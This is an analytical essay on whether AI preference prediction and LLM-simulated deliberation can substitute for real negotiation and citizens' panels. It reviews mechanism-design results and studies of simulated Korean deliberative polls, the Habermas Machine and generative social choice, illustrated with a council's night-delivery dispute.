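Nisan and Segal conclude that the only hope is to know in advance that people's preferences, or the probabilities of different preferences, fall within a limited class. A preference model can supply this knowledge. If it has learned that greengrocers usually need deliveries early in the week, it can skip most of the combinations. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built agents that question bidders in ordinary language and infer the rest. Their best design reached approximately efficient results with a fifth of the queries that a classical method needed. However, Dube points out that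 the experiments do not model the bidders' reasons to mislead their agents.

Inferring people's preferences doesn't make it easier to prove that the result is the best one. Nisan and Segal imagine an adviser who knows everybody's preferences and has to convince an outsider that an allocation is efficient. Each party checks the adviser's announcement against their own preferences and accepts or rejects it. The announcement must still contain the supporting prices, so it can be just as long as before. If the council's system publishes only a timetable, shops and residents can tell whether they prefer it to the ban, but not whether it is the best one available.

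### When prediction beats bargaining

The 19% advantage assumed perfect estimates. Suppose the system estimates both values correctly in a share q of cases, and its estimates in the remaining cases are unrelated to the truth. If its decisions are binding, the mistaken ones produce no gain on average, because harmful deliveries cancel out useful ones. The expected gain is then q/6, which exceeds 9/64 only if q is above 84%. If the proposed price is a final offer that either side may refuse, the two sides block the harmful deals, and the system needs to be right only about 77% of the time.

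The council could do nearly as well without predicting anything about these two people, by announcing a price of 1/2 and allowing the delivery if both accept. Neither can gain by lying, and the expected gain is 1/8, or 89% of what the best voluntary bargaining achieves. The share is this high because the values in the example are spread evenly. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) proves that no voluntary, unsubsidised rule that makes honesty best whatever the other side reports can guarantee any fixed share of the ideal gain across all distributions. A fixed price set without good information could therefore do very badly.

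Forcing people to accept the result is another way to reach the ideal. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier design by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet achieves full efficiency with honest reports and no outside subsidy, but some people can expect to do worse than if there were no deal. A council willing to impose a result could therefore reach the ideal of 1/6 by asking people for their preferences, without predicting them. When a binding simulation outperforms voluntary bargaining, part of the advantage may come from the council's power to override refusals rather than from the predictions.

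The formal results support asking people when they know what they want, the options are few and the council can be trusted to keep to its rule. They support prediction when there are too many combinations to ask about, or when the data are accurate and people had little chance or reason to distort them. The council could also combine the two by using a preference model to estimate the range of noise costs on similar streets, setting a price from that estimate, and letting this shop and this resident accept or refuse it. Since their own data would not affect the price, the shop and the resident would have no reason to distort them.

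## Simulating the exchange of reasons

In a bargaining model, people's preferences stay fixed, so each hour of noise is as bad for the residents at the end of the negotiation as at the start. Members of a citizens' panel, however, may hear something that changes their minds. A system that replaces the panel therefore has to predict those changes as well as the members' initial opinions.

One well-studied kind of panel is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue given time to consider it properly. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. It isn't unusual for the average opinion to change substantially.

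In a simulated deliberation, the developer gives each agent a persona, which may be a few demographic labels or an invented life story. A language model receives the persona, the question and the transcript so far, and writes what this person might say next. The program adds the reply to the transcript and moves on to the next agent, usually for several rounds. It also polls each agent privately before and after the discussion to count how many changed sides.

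Some simulated "assemblies" involve no discussion and, like the platform Pollitics, simulate only a poll. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a simulated "citizen assembly" to set target preferences for an AI model, but its artificial citizens only vote between two outcomes, and the share of votes for each outcome becomes the target.

For a simulated discussion to stand in for a real one, the agents have to start with the opinions of the people they represent and change them because of what others say. If the starting opinions are wrong, the agents represent different people, and if the opinions change for some other reason, the discussion in effect repeats the language model's own view. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues tested both conditions on six language models, using Korean surveys and a real Korean panel.

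### Starting opinions

Jang and colleagues gave 640 Korean personas eight two-option questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. One question was whether the government should first promote flexible work for parents or raise the cap on parental leave benefits. Flexible work was preferred by 61% of survey respondents, but by all the personas when simulated with GPT-6-sol, the study's main model.

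Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the human share by 29 percentage points on average. The personas were no better than chance at showing which groups favoured a position more. They matched the direction of the human difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in the other ten. For instance, Koreans aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to put stricter environmental penalties ahead of voluntary efforts, but personas aged 60 and over were the least likely of any age group to do so.

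The personas also disagreed too little within each group. On three environmental questions in their original form, with eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two matching personas. A simulated panel of young female graduates from Seoul would therefore have much less to argue about than a real one.

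Giving personas more detail than four demographic labels didn't reduce the error. The average error on the eight questions was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four labels and 31 with a full life story. The other five models had errors of 23 to 31 points. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses agents built from survey data to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, notes a related problem in earlier work, where even agents built from census data sometimes behaved inconsistently with their assigned demographics.

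### Agents that hear nobody

In each discussion, Jang and colleagues had six agents debate a question, three on each side. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, in two to four sentences, after reading everything the others had said. Depending on the model, between 41% and 50% of the agents changed sides. With GPT-6-sol, an even split turned into a clear majority on six of the seven questions that had enough personas on both sides. Anyone reading the transcripts would think the arguments had changed the agents' minds.

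The same agents then took part in a "sealed monologue", in which each spoke three times but saw only its own earlier contributions. The rooms ended up about as one-sided as they had after debate. On housing, an average of 5.70 of the six agents finished on the same side after a debate and 5.55 after monologues. On climate strategy, the figures were 5.95 and 6.00. For five of the six models, the difference averaged over all questions was reliably smaller than half an agent. When agents answered the survey again without speaking, 16% of answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Most of the shift toward one side therefore came from producing arguments, whether or not anybody replied.

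The starting balance of opinion in a room also made little difference to where it finished. On most questions, rooms that began unanimously for a position, unanimously against it or evenly divided all ended up close together, on the side most personas had chosen in the survey. The most likely explanation is that agents drift back to the language model's usual answer as they talk. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in earlier simulations of political debates, where agents assigned to opposing sides still conformed to the model's default norms.

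The other agents did have some influence. Individual rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. With GPT-6-sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent per room. The effect was strongest on environmental penalties, the only question that divided the model's personas. If simulation works at all, it may be on questions where the model doesn't strongly favor one answer.

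When Jang and colleagues added a line to the instructions reminding agents of their own survey answer before they first spoke, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, it fell from between 40% and 49% to 15% or less. The reminder seems to work by influencing what the agent says, which then keeps the agent on its original side. In a separate run, agents that had argued for an assigned side never left it, but 47% changed sides when the researchers removed the agents' own contributions from the transcript before the final survey. A developer can therefore make a panel of simulated citizens open-minded or stubborn by changing one sentence, and neither panel is evidence of how stubborn the council's residents are.

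Researchers make comparable checks on real people. Two of the three online deliberative polls in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had a control group that answered the same surveys without taking part. The discussion can't have caused changes that also occur in the control group.

### The reactors at Shin-Kori

In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed its members before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Of those who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after the materials and 59.2% at the end.

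These figures make the panel look more settled than it was. The share of members who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%, though the balance between the two sides barely moved.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, choosing them to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows support for resuming among those that took a side.

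| | Before information (%) | After reading material (%) | After discussion (%) | After sealed monologue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

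All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's was very slim. A government that relied on any of them would have received the opposite of the panel's advice. The sealed monologues also ended with majorities for halting, so the agents again didn't need to hear one another to reach this result.

When the researchers asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. To check whether information about the real outcome had affected the simulation, the researchers repeated it with an invented name for the plant. No model's results came more than two points closer to the real panel's, and three models' results were further away. A model can evidently report the outcome of a deliberation correctly and still fail to reproduce it by playing the participants.

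The agents distinguished between groups better here than in the national surveys. Where two groups of respondents differed by more than five points, the models correctly identified the group more favourable to resuming construction in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This may be because the Shin-Kori personas included party affiliation. But the models' estimates of each group's support were still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

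In another test, each agent read the same argument against its current position, with different labels saying who had made it. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents changed sides when the label named another participant, 34% when it named an expert, 75% when there was no label, and 93% when it said the agent itself had made the argument in its last turn. People may also trust an expert more than a neighbour, and the researchers had no human figures for comparison. But few residents would switch sides because somebody told them they had just argued for the other side.

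### What richer data or stronger models might fix

The Shin-Kori test put the agents at a disadvantage. Each persona contained only age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents exchanged a few sentences over three rounds, while the panel had three days with experts, moderators and time for questions. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. Part of the error may come from the summaries, which lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, while the panel's own materials slightly raised it among people. Because the organisers never released individual records from the later surveys, the study could compare only totals and can't show whether any agent changed in the same way as the person it represented.

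Richer data would fix some of this if it included the right facts. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 391 people in Britain gave their opinion on three topics, such as a universal basic income, read three Reddit comments on each, and gave their opinion again. An agent matched to each person read the same comments. When the agents knew the person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in their final answers. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from demographics and personality, all six went wrong. Adding those traits to a known starting opinion did not consistently help.

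A council could ask residents for their starting opinions fairly cheaply. But the agents still changed their opinions more often than people did, and by smaller amounts, and they chose neutral positions too often. Much of their accuracy probably came from the starting opinion, since people often kept theirs. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift". The agents' opinions are already slightly wrong after one round, and the next round starts from those errors, so they can accumulate over a discussion that lasts for days.

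Switching reasoning on seems less likely to help much. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, compared 12 models, six of which reason before answering, with 341 people who rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The reasoning models were closer to people's starting opinions by one statistical measure but further away by another. Eleven of the 12 models followed the opinions around them more closely than people did, while the other, a small reasoning model, barely responded to them. All 12 were open models that ran on the researchers' own computers, so the strongest current systems might do better. Size does seem to help. Pohl and colleagues found that errors for individuals generally shrank as models in the same family got larger, although newer models weren't always more accurate.

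The most encouraging results come from training models on real discussions. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) recorded 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each participant privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, chatted with the other three in turn, and rated it again. These records provided the individual histories that were missing for Shin-Kori. The researchers then gave agents each participant's demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first public post, and let the agents continue the discussion on their own.

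Without special training, the agents agreed with one another too quickly. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on a small Llama model. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on other groups' discussions, the drop was 0.06, much closer to the human figure. One participant began and ended convinced that mainstream news was biased. The untrained agent simulating this participant said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned agent kept its opinion. Fine-tuning also helped on topics not in the training data.

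This is real progress towards a simulation that changes as people do. But the agents were less accurate when they responded to one another's invented messages than when they read what the real participants had said, and a simulated panel has only invented messages. The discussions were also short chats between strangers, without experts or a joint recommendation to write. A council would probably need recordings of many real panels to train a model for its own purposes.

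The studies also found errors in opposite directions. Chuang and colleagues and Proma and colleagues found agents too ready to follow others. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) likewise found an average susceptibility to peers above 80% for every type of agent it tested. But the Korean agents discounted other participants' arguments. The difference may come from the instructions, or from whether agents see ratings, conversations or a single labelled argument. Until somebody explains it, developers can't simply apply a standard correction for agents that agree too much.

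### Uses that don't need a forecast

A simulation that can't predict a panel may still help the people who run one. Trainee facilitators, for example, could practise on simulated residents. They could step in when the haulier dominates the discussion, see how the others react, and then replay the meeting with a different intervention. The agents would need to be as difficult as people, even if they didn't hold the town's opinions. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants who discussed ethical questions with AI personas said that the agents seemed to agree with every opinion and take an interest in it, whatever character they had been assigned. Facilitators who had practised only with such agents would be poorly prepared for angry residents.

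Organisers could also test an agenda before using a panel's limited time on it. A trial run might show that the question "Should the ban be lifted?" leaves no room for a compromise on hours. *A deliberation experiment*, a guide to simulation software, sets up small panels with and without a member sceptical about spending, to see whether the decision changes. It recommends such experiments for developing theories and testing research materials, and warns that the agents are "models of discourse, not of people".

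In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) test the design of an online poll that shows each voter a short selection of other people's arguments. They measure how much of the full range of reasons the selection covers. In their simulations, coverage collapsed when coordinated voters flooded the system, but the system resisted flooding much better when it gave a link between arguments more weight the more people had proposed it. Because this result is about a ranking rule, it would be useful even if the simulated voters' opinions did not resemble those of real people.

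Simulation can also prepare citizens for actual deliberation. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and hiring. Users of their platform draft a policy, see a prediction of how much each interviewee would support it, and listen to recordings of the interviewees' reasons before revising the draft. In a randomised study with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted levels of support, and their policy statements acknowledged more points of view. The predictions matched 82% of the interviewees' votes on the two original policies, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy on policies the students wrote. Ravi and colleagues present the platform as preparation for deliberation and do not propose it as a replacement.

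Jang and colleagues see the most promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments. In their debates, the average GPT-6-sol agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first contribution and 4.1 by the end. The council could give such a list to its panel and ask what is missing, though having simulated the night-shift nurse's objections would be a poor reason not to invite her. In an emergency, when there is no time to convene anyone, officials could send a simulated discussion to the affected groups within hours and ask them to correct it. Either way, a real person has to read the arguments, because nobody has yet shown that agents cover those that people would make.

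Novelli and colleagues turn this kind of judgment into rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. If a party wants to learn how people form and justify their views by talking to one another, it needs a human group, however low the stakes. If it wants to compare several campaign messages, how far it can rely on simulation depends on how much harm an error could do. Personas based on little or no real data are acceptable for internal brainstorming. For operational choices, the party should base the simulation on better data and check it with people. For high-stakes choices such as paid advertising, a simulation may suggest what to test, but the party should not act without evidence from real voters.

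By these rules, the council could use agents to choose the clearest wording for a leaflet about night deliveries, but not to replace the panel, whose purpose is to let people form views together. Novelli and colleagues base this prohibition on faults in current simulations, including excessive agreement and the loss of minority views. If repeated tests showed that fine-tuned agents lacked those faults, the council would need a different argument for keeping the panel.

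Two of their other concerns would remain. One is "results shopping", in which officials rerun a simulation until it gives the answer they want. This is easy if a single line of instructions determines how many agents change sides, so the council would at least have to publish its instructions and every run. The other is that organisations that rarely hold real discussions may lose the ability to interpret them, and may not be able to regain it quickly when a difficult decision comes up.

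### Why a good transcript proves so little

Even if the council commissions a simulation only to collect arguments, officials will read the transcript and may be impressed by it. The Discourse Quality Index scores each contribution to a discussion on qualities that could impress them, including how well the speaker justifies a position, whether they appeal to the common good, and how much respect they show. Jang and colleagues had two AI models from other developers score the GPT-6-sol debates on these three qualities and on reciprocity, meaning whether a speaker responds to a specific earlier point. By the last round, 94% of contributions responded to one, and about three-quarters of the agents had given reasons for both sides.

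But the sealed monologues scored at least as well. They averaged 2.15 for justification on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.95 for the debates, and scored slightly higher on respect and the common good. Rooms in which no agent changed its mind scored higher on respect than rooms in which nearly half did, and more of their agents argued both sides. The scores are rough, and two human coders often disagreed about how well a contribution was justified. Still, none of the measures identified the discussions in which agents had influenced one another.

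These models produce courteous, well-reasoned transcripts whether or not their agents hold the same opinions as the public, respond to one another's arguments or change their positions, so reading a transcript gives the council almost no reason to revise its estimate of what a real panel would decide. The council would learn more from evidence that the same system had correctly predicted the results of earlier panels on similar questions without having seen those results.

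Even agents that did persuade one another might do so with arguments that wouldn't persuade the people they represent. Pohl and colleagues asked their participants and the matching agents to rank the comments they had read by how convincing they were. For all six models, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. The models' rankings were also largely the same whatever persona they were playing, while people's rankings differed widely. A careful explanation of delivery costs might persuade simulated residents but annoy the real ones, who might instead be persuaded by a driver's offer to switch off his engine while unloading.

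## What exchange brings to light that no data contain

A driver who offers to switch off his engine while unloading may have had no such plan when the meeting began. He makes the offer because a resident has just complained about engines idling under her window. The council won't find that offer in its files beforehand, however thoroughly it searches them.

### Why hold a contest?

Hayek argues in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) that a contest makes sense only if nobody knows who will win. His examples include sports events, examinations, government contracts and poetry prizes. In 1945 he had written mostly about facts that somebody already knows, but here he adds that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown. Economists who begin with a given list of scarce goods leave this out, because competition reveals which things are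 goods and how scarce they are. Much of people's skill also consists of noticing opportunities. They can't report this skill to a government agency, and they can use it only when prices indicate what others want.

Competition is therefore valuable only to the extent that its results are unpredictable, so the argument gives no reason to hold talks whose outcome really is predictable. If shops and residents on thirty similar streets had all settled on eleven o'clock, negotiating on a thirty-first would probably reveal very little.

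Hayek accepts that his theory of competition is hard to test. An experiment is hardly worth running if the observer already knows the facts that competition is supposed to find, but without knowing them, nobody can measure how many it missed. Simulation has a milder version of this problem, since the council can compare a simulated deal with a real one only on streets that held real talks. How much those comparisons show about another street depends on how similar it is. Hayek thought economic theory could predict the general pattern of a result but not its details, and the same may be true of simulation. A system might reliably predict that residents will trade some quiet hours for money, but not that somebody will suggest a different kind of van.

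Hayek's argument applies imperfectly to a single negotiation. In a market, rivals try different things at the same time, and those who guess wrong lose money. The street has one set of talks and one rule, so a bad idea may survive because nobody tries the alternative. Three streets that each tried a different rule for six months would be closer to what he had in mind.

He also concedes that markets produce less than we could with a computer that held everything anyone knows or could find out. He considers this comparison unfair because nobody has such a computer, so he compares markets with methods people can actually use. By the same standard, the council should compare the simulation it can buy with the talks it would actually hold, where some stakeholders would be absent and others would talk too much.

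### Owners and entrepreneurs

Some businesspeople expect data to make this kind of discovery unnecessary. P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process* quotes Jack Ma of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who predicts that big data and AI will let planners find the market's invisible hand and finally achieve a planned economy.

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reply that this repeats Lange's mistake of treating the problem as one of computing data. They argue that the knowledge a planner needs "only emerges through the exchange of property rights". An owner who can keep a thing or sell it has to decide what it is worth to him, and until he does, there is no valuation to record. On the shopping street, the ban gives residents something like a property right in quiet nights. If a shop offers the tenant above the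 bakery £200 a year to give up her quiet nights, she has to work out what they are worth to her, perhaps for the first time. She would not have to do this if the council could lift the ban without her agreement.

In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) deny that this settles the matter. They argue that planning might be able to do the same knowledge work as markets, depending partly on technology that is still changing. They add that many socialist proposals, from Lange's onwards, keep something very like a market for consumer goods. This narrows the disagreement largely to whether planners can manage factories without markets.

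In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli offers a different explanation of why planners lack data, which distinguishes three levels of agency. A speed camera is merely active, because it issues a fine whenever a car speeds. A chess program is reactive, because it can choose its moves but not its goal. A person who abruptly leaves the office for a walk by the lake is proactive, because she has given herself a new goal.

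Martinelli argues that markets depend on entrepreneurs who are proactive in this sense. When a trader decides to import copper, traffic in the Suez Canal starts to matter to his business. It didn't matter before, so no planner had a reason to include it in a model of that business. Martinelli concludes that AI can't replace entrepreneurs, since its goals always come from its developers, its training data or its users.

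The copper example is persuasive, but the conclusion about AI doesn't follow from it. A system with no will of its own, given the goal of finding a deal both sides will accept, can still discover that canal traffic or the width of the greengrocer's back door is relevant. Martinelli also classes governments as merely reactive, because their goals come from their members. A citizens' panel would be reactive for the same reason, yet its members can come up with new ideas.

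### What changes during the talks

Preferences about night deliveries can be missing from the data in the same way as Martinelli's canal traffic. People often form a preference only when they face a choice, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) demonstrated in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They played an unpleasant, high-pitched sound through headphones to participants, mostly MIT students. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing more of it, with real money at stake.

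Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 asked for about 60. The arbitrary first number influenced how much people asked for, and the two groups' answers didn't converge as they heard the sound repeatedly. Yet both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, so each group's answers looked like those of people who knew how much the noise bothered them.

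The council's bargaining formula assigned the residents a loss of 2 for each hour of noise. If the price the tenant would accept depends on the first number she hears, there may be no single true price for a model to predict. Real bargaining doesn't solve this, because the shops can open with a low offer and pull her price down. But any predicted price assumes a particular way of asking, which somebody at the council or the software company has chosen. In actual talks, the tenant can at least reply that an offer of £200 is ridiculous, or ask what residents got on the next street.

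People also learn from one another what harm a rule does. Most residents think the ban protects everybody's sleep. The nurse who works nights can tell them that it pushes lorries into the hours when she is in bed, and that some deliveries after dark would be a relief. The council might have inferred her hours from a staff rota, but it could not have recorded how her neighbours would respond, because they hadn't yet heard about her problem. Some might accept two evenings of deliveries a week for her sake, and others might not care. They can also question her, which makes it easier to tell a real hardship from an exaggerated one.

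Sometimes people also invent an option that nobody had listed. During the talks, the haulier mentions that his firm has two electric vans on order for another town. A resident says she could live with those if they didn't beep when reversing. A driver explains that he could avoid reversing if the shops kept the rear yard clear. The parties are now discussing vans and a yard, although the agenda covered only hours.

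A vote among fixed options can't produce a new one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could only choose to stay in the European Union or leave it, even though an intermediate option might have had more support. However, the council's system had also proposed electric vans until eleven, without any talks. A defence of real exchange therefore has to take account of systems that can write new options.

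### The Habermas Machine step by step

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine both writes options and predicts how people would vote on them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. It works as follows:

1. About five participants each spend five minutes privately writing down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
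2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, using that person's written opinion.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
5. The participants read the leading drafts, rank them themselves, and write criticisms of the winner.
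6. The machine uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants rank those too. They finish by choosing between the original winner and the revised one.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had received some training and could earn a bonus. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this is a modest benchmark. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Predicting preferences was therefore useful, but it only determined which drafts people saw. Real people supplied the opinions and criticisms and chose the winning statements, and the machine had learned its task from 2,110 other people.

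Another of the experiments comes close to testing whether exchange adds information. After 245 participants had criticised a first statement, they ranked new statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received their criticisms. They preferred the statements from the version with the criticisms, even after the researchers adjusted for the statements' length. The criticisms must have contained useful information that the machine had not extracted from the participants' opening paragraphs.

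Jarrett and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, because their fine-tuned stand-ins wrote such criticisms with little or no loss of estimated agreement. But the two results conflict only if real people would have liked the statements as much as the AI model estimated.

In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph, written about a quarter of an hour earlier. If a council had collected those paragraphs as data, most of the people who wrote them would no longer have considered them the best record of their views. Participants reported moving towards the group's opinion in only 30% of rounds and no change in 60%, so often the machine had probably just put their view more fully than they had managed in five minutes. A longer interview could also record that fuller view, but it couldn't record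 an opinion that the participant didn't yet hold.

The experiments also cast some doubt on how much people learn just from hearing one another. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, which grows as the group becomes more united. The gap rose by about eight percentage points on average when people used the machine. It didn't change in 75 other groups, where participants only read and rated one another's opinions. If the same is true on the street, hearing the nurse describe her day may not be enough, and the residents may also need a concrete proposal that takes account of it.

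### From one statement to a representative set

Fish and colleagues use similar components for a different purpose. Their system writes a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion, with each statement standing for an equal share of the people. In their trial, 100 Americans described their views on abortion and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate any new statement. Its average error on ratings withheld from the model was 0.93 points.

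To write five statements for 100 people, the system first looks for one that at least 20 of them would rate highly. It sorts people with similar views into clusters, uses GPT-4o to draft a statement for each cluster, and keeps the draft whose 20th-highest predicted rating is best. It assigns this statement to the 20 people predicted to like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80.

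Fish and colleagues prove that this method would be fair in a precise sense if the model's drafts and predictions were perfect. No 20 people could then name another statement that all of them rate at or above some level while each rates their assigned statement below that level.

A fresh sample of 100 Americans then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". However, a list that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt got the same response from 78, so most of the success didn't depend on the elaborate procedure.

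The 84% is evidence against a strong version of Hayek's argument, because the people in the second sample had contributed nothing to the statements and still recognised their own opinions. But Americans have argued about abortion for decades, so most adults have had time to work out what they think, while few people have a settled opinion about electric vans at half past ten. The list also includes opposing positions, whereas the street needs one rule.

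For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the system's statements and on statements they had written themselves. They would adopt the system's list only if none of their own statements showed that it had left out a large enough group.

### When AI judges the result too

In a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) removed the human judges. Their system needs only ordinary text about each person, such as a drug review or comments on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. They considered it infeasible to have the writers rate the finished lists, so a second AI judge scored them. By its scores, the new system's lists beat those of four simpler methods on every dataset.

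The researchers checked both AI judges, the one inside the system and the one that scored its lists, against the votes of 51 real people in Bowling Green. For 84% of these voters, each judge gave higher average scores to comments the person had voted for than to comments they had voted against. But across voters, the size of this difference had a correlation of only 0.13 between the two judges. The researchers take this low correlation as a sign that the second judge is independent of the first.

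It may also mean that neither judge measures the strength of people's preferences well. If both were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would have a correlation of only about 0.36 with the real differences, since 0.36 squared is 0.13. The council could use judges like these to learn which way a resident leans, but they would be a poor guide to how strongly she feels.

Boehmer and colleagues also prove how prediction errors limit what any such system can promise. Suppose the predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, and the statements the system writes can fall short of the best possible ones by up to δ in people's ratings. The system may then leave a group with statements that are worse than one it could have had by as much as

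2β + δ

No method that relies on the same predictions and drafts can guarantee a smaller shortfall. The prediction error counts twice because the system can overrate the statement it gives a group and underrate one it rejects. If the predictions and the drafts are each off by one level on a six-level scale, the shortfall can reach three levels.

The researchers would eventually like to apply the method to city budgets, where the system would have to invent projects, estimate their costs and find ones that appeal to voters. They considered this beyond GPT-4o but thought later models might manage it.

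### If machines can invent

That expectation was reasonable. AI systems in 2026 produce original results in mathematics and science, so a defence of real talks can't depend on machines being unable to think of anything new. A good system might well propose the vans, the rear yard and three other ideas the haulier would never have thought of.

Mathematicians can check each step of a new proof instead of taking it on trust, and a computer can often do this for them. Some features of a delivery plan are equally easy to check. An engineer can measure how loud the van is and check whether it fits into the yard. But whether the plan is acceptable to the people on the street depends on what they decide once they understand it. A model can predict that they would accept it, and may be right, but only if they would in fact accept.

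Levine and colleagues expected simulated bargains to be less reliable in unusual situations, and the same should hold for truly new options. So the more inventive a system is, the more it needs real people to judge its proposals. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says that any model is unlikely ever to predict participants' preferences perfectly, and suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them. The tenant could then see that the system predicts she will accept the vans, and tell it about the beeping.

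Real judges can't make up for everything a system leaves out. If it never drafts the option with the rear yard, nobody can vote for it. Tessler and colleagues made sure the drafts differed, but included no way to ensure that they represented the whole range of opinion. (The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali have further doubts about letting a model write the options.) The council could reduce the problem by letting shops and residents add their own proposals.

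### Running out of fresh evidence

The council's system works as well as it does because people on this street and others have written letters, made offers and refused them. If simulation replaces those exchanges, the council will stop getting the evidence that the simulation depends on. Suppose one household in ten moves away each year. After seven years, fewer than half of the households in the council's records would still live on the street, and those that remained might have had babies, changed jobs or got used to things they once minded.

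Simulated choices can't fill the gap. Suppose the council asks 50 residents about the vans and 30 are in favour. Sampling error alone means true support could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If the council then builds a model from these answers and generates 5,000 simulated ones, support will seem to lie between about 59% and 61%, even though the council still knows only what the 50 residents told it.

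Training new models on the output of old ones can make matters worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text from its predecessor, and found that rare cases tended to disappear first. The nurse is a rare case on the street. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data. That helps preserve variety, but old text can't show what has changed since people wrote it.

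A system could keep sampling real choices, as Cottrell and Cockshott's plan for a socialist economy does by letting consumers' purchases steer production. Martinelli objects that entrepreneurs also serve wants nobody has yet expressed, and that the plan doesn't provide for this.

The reply succeeds for existing goods. People buy bread every week whether or not a planner is watching, so there is always new evidence of their preferences. Residents, however, don't regularly choose between delivery rules. They live under whichever rule the council has adopted, and their behaviour afterwards can be misleading. If those who can't stand the vans move out, a later survey of the street will find that the residents are content.

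The council can sample real choices about deliveries only by holding talks in which people make them. It could select one street in ten by lottery, let talks there settle the delivery rule, and use simulation for the rest. This would be a sensible use of both methods, because the talks would show where the predictions had gone wrong and produce new options that the system could propose elsewhere. If the haulier's idea about the rear yard worked on one street, the other nine could hear about it within a week. Over time, the council could hold fewer talks on the kinds of street where its predictions were consistently correct.

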